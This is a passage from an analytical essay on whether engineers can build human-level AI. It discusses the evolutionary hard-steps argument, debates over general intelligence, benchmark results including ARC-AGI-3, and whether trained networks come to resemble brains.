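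Later research has strengthened the third step. According to *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, the slowly brightening Sun will make Earth unfit for complex life in about 1 billion years. Intelligence therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, rather than about halfway.

### Picking locks against the clock

Carter proposed that evolution had to take a few hard steps to produce intelligence. A hard step is an evolutionary change expected to take longer than its planet stays habitable. *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), studied how the timing of such steps would look to the beings who resulted from them. Shulman and Bostrom quote his example about locks.

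A person has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear about the attempt only if it succeeds, which by a rough calculation happens about once in 10,000 attempts. In Hanson's example of a success, the five times, from shortest to longest, are 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours.

The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three times are too similar for anyone to tell which lock usually takes an hour and which takes a hundred. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts, because any attempt in which it took longer than an hour would have failed. On average, the time left at the end is about as long as each hard lock took.

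So the time left over is a clue to the number of hard locks. The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose that a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year. Over t years, its chance of happening is about λt. For two steps, the chance that both happen is about λ₁t × λ₂t, but they happen in the right order only half the time. For n steps, only one ordering in n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is right, so the chance of completing all of them by time t is about

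λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!

This chance grows as tⁿ. With one hard step, doubling the time doubles the chance of success, while with seven it multiplies the chance by 2⁷, or 128. Among planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period of length T, the fraction that have succeeded by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel out, so the times of successful attempts don't show how hard the hard steps were. The formula also implies that the average time left over is T/(n + 1).

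Shulman and Bostrom put Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining, which is exactly the average time that four hard steps would leave. With n hard steps, the fraction of successful planets that evolve intelligence at least as early as Earth did is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ, or 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21 per cent, which is Hanson's figure.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth |
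|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 14 | 4% |
| 20 | 1% |

There is no sharp limit on the number of hard steps, since events with a 21 per cent chance happen fairly often. But a hundred hard steps would give Earth's timing a chance of one in five billion. Carter first estimated only one or two steps, because he thought the Sun had half of its useful life ahead of it. With less time remaining, more steps fit the evidence, and he revised his estimate in a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

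### What the timing leaves open

Intelligence may have been very unlikely to evolve even if it required only a few hard steps, since a single step with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's timing well. The argument is more useful for showing when the hard steps could have occurred. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was the origin of human intelligence. The other six would fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period very probably contained no more than one hard step.

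The evolution of human intelligence might still have included a hard step. One of Carter's two original candidates was the "final breakthrough in cerebral development". The evidence that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain counts against this suggestion, but the timing doesn't.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that would not affect the timing. In their scenario, nervous systems evolve quickly on most living planets, but most designs cannot grow into anything as capable as a human brain. The first design to evolve fills the available niches and shuts out the rest. Most planets would then be stuck with a limited design from an early stage. On the few with a good first design, evolution would continue at the normal pace, and the inhabitants would see nothing unusual in the fossil record.

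The fact that we orbit the Sun rather than a lighter star is mild evidence against a large number of hard steps. Stars slightly lighter than the Sun are more common than stars like the Sun, and Shulman and Bostrom report that planets around them may stay habitable for several billion years longer. Under the tⁿ rule, with seven hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for twice as long as Earth would have 128 times the chance of producing intelligent life. If there were many hard steps, most civilisations should therefore live near lighter stars, unless planets there are unsuitable for some other reason.

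### Improbable steps or late conditions?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, support Carter's conclusion. They consider transitions such as the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life and intelligence. They combine the dates of such transitions with uninformative priors, which are starting probabilities meant to favour no particular answer. In their model, the expected waiting times for these transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, "perhaps by many orders of magnitude".

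The last part of this result probably depends more on the priors than on the dates. As the lock example shows, dates can help distinguish a hard step from an easy one, but they provide very little evidence of how hard a hard step was. If a prior spreads its probability evenly over many orders of magnitude, much of that probability will remain on enormous waiting times, because the dates can't rule them out.

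Carter found it hard to think of a reason why intelligence would have evolved late if it was easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge this part of the argument by proposing that intelligence could not evolve until Earth's surface became suitable.

The main example is oxygen. Judging by the world's highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's atmospheric oxygen to live somewhere permanently. Oxygen did not reliably reach this level until 400 to 420 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for people for only about the last 9 per cent of its history. Open-air fires need more, about 88 per cent of today's level. Complex cells and animals need far less, but they probably could not have evolved in the first half of Earth's history, when the air contained almost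 no oxygen.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps were improbable. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average. Mills and colleagues grant that this pattern fits the hard-steps model, but they give other reasons why a step might appear only once in the record:

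- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once captured a bacterium and turned it into a permanent photosynthetic part, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done the same with another bacterium, 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out in the remote past, nobody would know.
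- The first lineage to take a step may fill the niche and keep others out.
- A step may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen, for example, and then filled the air with it.

This argument weakens Carter's third step, because the late arrival of intelligence no longer shows that it is hard to evolve, though the argument doesn't show that it is easy. Mills and colleagues say that they have not refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen may have been unlikely. They propose testing their view by examining the atmospheres of distant planets. If they are right, many Earthlike planets that are old enough should have atmospheres rich in oxygen.

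If Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, there was probably at most one hard step between the first land animals and people. If the air became breathable 400 million years ago and will stay so for another 1.1 billion years, people appeared about 27 per cent of the way through the period in which they could have lived. For n hard steps within this period, the chance of finishing them so early is 0.27ⁿ, which is 7 per cent for two steps and 2 per cent for three.

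### Luck that an engineer would have to repeat

Even if intelligent life is as rare as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues believe, machine intelligence may not be much harder to build. That depends on which steps in evolution were improbable. Most of the evolutionary transitions they consider concern living things in general rather than minds. Shulman points out that engineers don't have to design multicellular life, since they already have computers. They also don't need an oxygen-rich atmosphere to evolve, or a planet that escapes large meteorites. If the origin of complex cells was a one-in-a-trillion event, intelligent life may be extremely rare in the universe, but that wouldn't make a programmer's job harder.

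Engineers therefore need a narrower premise than the one in the evolutionary argument. For them, it is enough that human-level intelligence was not hard to evolve once animals had nervous systems. The evidence for this is better, because examples of convergent evolution come from much of that period and, according to the timing argument, few hard steps could have occurred in it.

Luck in the design of neurons would be more serious. Mathematical models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that these models may miss something subtle that matters. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to find that feature, engineers using simpler artificial units might never reach human-level intelligence and might not know why. However, worms and flies have neurons too, so researchers who emulate small brains have a chance of discovering what is missing.

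Luck in the overall design of the brain could matter just as much and would be harder to detect. The ancestor that people share with crows and octopuses may have had an unusual nervous system that natural selection could keep extending. Convergent evolution can't rule this out, because all the clever animals descend from that ancestor. The timing can't rule it out either if poor designs usually arise first and shut out good ones. Shulman lists this possibility alongside two others, that intelligence evolves fairly easily and that a hard step separates people from apes, crows and octopuses.

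These possibilities lead to different expectations about AI. If the luck came early, in a design that scales well, engineers who find such a design may move quickly from mouse or chimpanzee level to human level. Shulman warns that human-level AI might then arrive with little notice. If the hard step came between apes and people, engineers could build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee and remain stuck there for a long time.

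How much this luck matters also depends on the engineers' method. If only one planet in a million gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, engineers who rerun evolution should expect to need about a million times as much computation as evolution used on one planet. Engineers who emulate a brain don't need to repeat the luck, because they copy an existing design. For engineers who work out their own design, the effect depends on why evolution needed luck. If good designs are common but small improvements don't lead to them, engineers can reach them by making large changes, which natural selection could not do. If good designs are extremely rare, foresight helps much less, and engineers would have more reason to study the one evolution found.

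## What present AI systems show

If engineers have already built a machine with human-level generality, nobody needs the example of evolution to show that they can. Some researchers think this has happened, and others deny it, partly because they disagree about what generality is and partly because today's strongest systems are much better at some tasks than at others. People also disagree about how much credit the engineers deserve, because language models got most of their knowledge from human writing.

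### Are people general?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that human intelligence is itself specialised. In one of his examples, people are good at drawing a route through a set of dots that is close to the shortest possible. He says they would be worse at finding the longest route than a program that always jumps to the farthest dot it hasn't visited. The two tasks look mathematically similar, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

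Yann LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he objects to people using the term to mean human-level intelligence, because humans are highly specialised. They are bad at chess, for example, because they can't explore enough sequences of moves or hold them in memory.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

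The point about Turing machines proves little, because even very simple devices can run any program if they have unlimited memory, but that doesn't provide a way to find the right program. According to the trading site Webull, LeCun replied that the brain is a universal computer in theory but a highly inefficient one for most problems.

A counting argument supports LeCun's view that human intelligence is not universal. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2ⁿ) different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer. For 60 inputs, that is about 2^(10¹⁸) rules. A brain whose wiring holds 10¹⁵ bits can be in at most 2^(10¹⁵) states, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of them. The same is true of every computer of similar size. Hassabis's examples instead concern the very wide range of things people can learn to do in the world they live in.

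### What "no free lunch" rules out

Hassabis's concession refers to a group of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns search methods that try one candidate after another and see a score for each:

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

Here A and B are any two search methods, f is a problem, and d is the list of scores a method produces in m different trials. The sum runs over all possible problems. So if every problem counts equally, the two methods are equally likely to produce any given list of scores, and neither is better on average.

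A similar theorem applies to learning. Suppose someone knows which of three mushrooms are poisonous and has to predict whether a fourth is. There are 16 possible combinations of poisonous and safe for the four mushrooms. Knowing the first three leaves two combinations, one in which the fourth is poisonous and one in which it is safe. If all 16 are equally likely, a person who expects similar mushrooms to have similar effects will be right half the time, and so will a person who expects the opposite.

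Real mushrooms follow a pattern, because similar ones often contain the same poisons. Nearly all the problems that Wolpert and Macready sum over have no pattern, and a learner can fail at them and still do well in our world. Their theorems rule out a method that is best at every conceivable problem. They apply to people and natural selection as much as to machines, so they can't show that a machine will fall short of a person.

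They do imply that a good learner needs biases that suit its world. Natural selection gave humans theirs. Engineers can build biases into a machine or let it learn them from data, and people produced most of the data used to train language models.

### The claim that it has arrived

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that human-level AI already exists. They assumed that people have general intelligence, setting aside the view that nobody does, and compared machines with actual people. No person is good at everything or free of mistakes, so they didn't require a machine to be. They also didn't require it to work the way a person does.

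Chen and colleagues cite as evidence a Turing test from March 2025, in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. They also point to strong results in mathematics, science, programming and creative writing. They accuse critics who find a new missing ability after each success of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Chen and colleagues were in a minority when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers in March 2025. In that survey, which they cite, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

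A reply on a philosopher's blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects to treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. A system can be intelligent in many fields, and so general in an ordinary sense, without matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that abilities that go together in healthy people don't have to go together in a machine. We can safely assume that a student who passes a hard mathematics exam also remembers what happened yesterday. If a machine passes the exam, we know that it can do mathematics, but we still have to check its memory.

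### Scoring one ability at a time

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tested two models on ten broad abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and weighted the ten abilities equally in the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
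| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In the table, GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Several companies have released stronger models since, so the table is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, but it shows how uneven a capable model's abilities can be.

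The total depends on how one combines the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, and objects to giving memory the same weight as speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero.

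A human case suggests that zero would be too harsh. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus of Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. But he could not have learned an unfamiliar profession, and human-level generality includes unfamiliar tasks.

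High marks in all ten rows wouldn't settle that either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this kind of definition measures breadth across subjects rather than the ability to cope with new conditions.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, focuses on new situations. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

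On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation published two sets of scores for it. They differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for games whose details were not public:

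| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

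OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before the launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, it reported that Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Allowing this seems reasonable, since human players don't forget their thoughts after every move. The foundation answers that a future AGI should manage with notes alone, but it now publishes both scores. The table suggests that memory arrangements matter more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra solved nearly everything with the Provider Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting.

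Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects in each game and the rules they followed. These results are hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training. Developers could practise on the public games, so the format was familiar, but the hidden games had new rules.

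OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize declined to call it that, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score on its games would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

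### Where the best models are still weak

Progress in one area doesn't guarantee progress in others. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

The leading model changed again on 28 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's new model first on its index of nine tests, with a score of 59. Only selected users had access to the model then. Carbon led on four of the nine tests, including scientific tasks and factual knowledge, but not on programming or office work. Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 was one point behind and Astra was two points behind. The index compares models with one another, not with people, so a score of 59 doesn't mean 59 per cent of human ability.

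One of the nine tests, which rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones on a scale from −100 to +100, reveals a weakness. Carbon scored 54, the best of any model, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) concludes that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts.

The lack of learning after deployment, one of the gaps that Zador and colleagues named, is more serious. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis also lists such continual learning among the breakthroughs still needed for AGI (Bouchard, 2025). In January 2026, eight months before Astra, he said existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Astra's success doesn't close this gap, because Astra learned each game within one session, with the help of a record of that session. A new nurse or plumber keeps learning for years, and gets better at noticing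 what matters as well as at remembering what happened. A large store of notes might let a model improve in the same way, but a short puzzle game can't show whether it does.

It is harder to judge whether AI systems can do research without human help. OpenAI says in its July article that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. If the proof is correct, a language model has added something substantial to human knowledge. Mathematics suits machines, though, because people have already stated the problem and a proof can be checked line by line.

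Ideas in other fields take longer to check. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues gave 43 researchers ideas for experiments, some written by experts and some by a language model, without saying which. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas at least as highly as the experts' on paper, but after seeing the results they lowered the model's scores much more than the experts'. Newer models may well do better. The experiment mainly shows that a plausible research proposal is weak evidence of an ability to do research. Leading models also fell short in Epoch AI's tests on its own work.

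On this evidence, present systems can do a much wider range of tasks than AlphaGo could, and they can learn some unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do. Nobody has shown that any present system can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, particularly those that take months to learn. Chen and colleagues are right that perfection is the wrong standard, but being unable to learn a job by doing it is a substantial limitation.

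### The debt to human writing

Language models look like good evidence that engineers can build intelligent machines without copying the brain, but an obvious objection is that these models copy what brains have produced. A model that solves a chemistry problem was trained on many worked solutions by people, whereas natural selection produced human intelligence without any such examples. Engineers may have only transferred intelligence from people to machines, which could be much easier than producing it in the first place.

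This objection weakens the use of language models as proof that engineers can repeat what evolution did. It hardly affects the claim that a capable machine can have a very different design from a brain, since the finished model has that design wherever its knowledge came from.

Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" favoured general methods over human knowledge, thinks that language models' dependence on people also limits what they can become. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen. The animal acts, sees the result and does better next time. A model in pretraining has no goal to achieve in the world and gets no feedback on whether its statements are true. Squirrels learn without being shown thousands of examples of correct behaviour, and Sutton thinks that understanding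 how they do so would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, developed the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify which attempts had succeeded.

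Patel replied that people imitate too. Burke and Wills could not work out for themselves how to prepare nardoo safely, and most of what any adult knows came from somebody else. He also thinks imitation prepares a learner well for learning from experience. A learner that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from, but a model that has read a lot of mathematics will solve some problems by chance.

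The reply works well for an individual but less well for humanity as a whole, which had no older civilisation to copy. Somebody had to be the first to prepare nardoo, and somebody the first to write down a number. A machine that could only inherit knowledge would be like a well-read person who never has a new idea. Researchers could test whether a model has this limitation by training it only on text from before some discovery and seeing whether it can make the discovery itself. They would have to keep all later knowledge out of the training text, and an earlier cutoff would leave them less text to use.

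### Learning without human examples

Game-playing programs provide the clearest evidence that machines can learn without human examples. In 2017 Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Within hours it played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

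AlphaGo Zero played better than the version that started by learning from human games. But Silver's team gave it the rules, which let it simulate any move instantly and determine with certainty who had won. AlphaZero also had to train separately for each game, so each trained system, like AlphaGo, could play only one game.

Other systems have learned a wider range of tasks. In 2023 Jakob Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an agent called AdA in a simulated world with a vast number of possible tasks, each with partly hidden rules. On a new task, AdA experimented for a few minutes and improved about as quickly as human players did. It learned to explore by practicing rather than by watching people, which is roughly what Sutton has in mind. But its world was tiny compared with ours, and people had designed the space of tasks.

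Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a program called Dreamer had learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. The player first has to gather wood, make tools and dig for iron. Dreamer built an internal model of how the game responds to actions and practised inside it. The researchers still helped by rewarding it for reaching each of twelve stages on the way.

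Language models can now learn without human examples in the later stages of their training. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded one of its pretrained models for correct final answers to mathematics problems, without showing it how people solve them. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6 to more than 70 per cent and learned to check its own work. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further and let a model invent its own programming exercises, with a computer checking the answers.

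All these language models were first trained on human text, and some evidence suggests that they owe most of their later success to it. In another 2025 paper, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when both had a few hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models choose good methods more reliably, without giving them new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues disagree, reporting in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training on more varied problems produced solutions that the original model never found, however many attempts it had.

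Some of what pretraining provides may not depend on human content. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes networks that were trained, before they saw any text, on artificial patterns generated by simple rules for updating a grid of cells. After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the networks learned language faster and predicted it better. They also outperformed networks that had instead received ten times as much extra text. A plausible explanation is that both kinds of data teach a network to infer a hidden rule from what it has just seen. But the networks still had to learn language itself from text written by people.

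So far, machines have learned without human examples only in environments whose rules people wrote, and they have become broadly capable only after training on human writing. Nobody has produced broad capability without human examples, as natural selection did. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 comes closest in one respect, because it discovered the games' rules by trying things, but it had already been pretrained.

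### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

Capable machines might turn out to be brainlike even if engineers do not copy the brain. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that large neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if their designs and training data differ. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

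To compare two networks, they give both the same N items, such as pictures with matching captions. For each item x, they find the k items that network f treats as most similar to it, and do the same for network g. The overlap is

m(x) = |S_f(x) ∩ S_g(x)|/k

where S_f(x) and S_g(x) are the two sets of neighbours. If each network lists ten neighbours for a picture of a dog and three items are on both lists, the overlap is 0.3. The final score is the average for all the items.

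Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representations resemble those of networks trained only on images. They suggest that there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, so capable networks tend towards the same solution. The resemblance was modest, though. On a score that compares each item's ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand items, the best pairs reached about 0.16 out of 1, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

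Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that some common measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, the overall agreement mostly disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items are neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with millions of items instead of a thousand, and the agreement fell sharply. In a small collection, a dog's nearest neighbour may be the only other dog, whereas in a large one two networks have to agree about which of ten thousand dogs is most similar. Networks that learn from pictures and text therefore seem to share broad categories more than fine detail.

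To compare an artificial neural network with a brain, researchers show the same images to the network and an animal. They use some of the images to find a weighted sum of the network's units that matches each neuron's activity, then test the match on the remaining images. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict more accurately the activity of neurons in the part of a monkey's cortex that responds to objects. Nobody had trained the networks to imitate a brain, although their layered design came from studies of the visual cortex.

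This trend has not continued. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most accurate newer networks predicted these neurons less well than some older ones. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2025. The models' activity became more like that of human language areas as they learned grammar, but the resemblance levelled off early in training, while their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve.

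Some of the similarity between language models and the brain may also come from how it is measured. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) examined three widely used sets of brain recordings. In one, sentence length and a word's position in the sentence accounted for much of what a language model had seemed to explain. When they divided the data in a common way, a trivial measure of how close in time two recordings were predicted brain activity better than the language model did.

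Shared experience is another likely cause of the resemblance between AI systems and brains. When Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained the same kind of vision network on different pictures in 2025, ordinary photographs made it more brainlike than satellite images or pictures of cells. For language models, the resemblance is even less surprising, because people wrote the text they are trained on. Neither case shows that all ways of developing intelligence produce similar systems.

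If the convergence is real, it supports the case for ignoring the brain, because training will find the representations an intelligent system needs without anyone copying them. It also gives some support to Hassabis and colleagues, who expected few designs to work. A machine that arrived at the brain's representations independently would have no neurons, but it would resemble the brain at the level of algorithms, which is the level they wanted to borrow from. The evidence that networks become less like brains as they improve suggests instead that a variety of designs can work. That evidence comes from systems that already outperform people at some of the relevant tasks.
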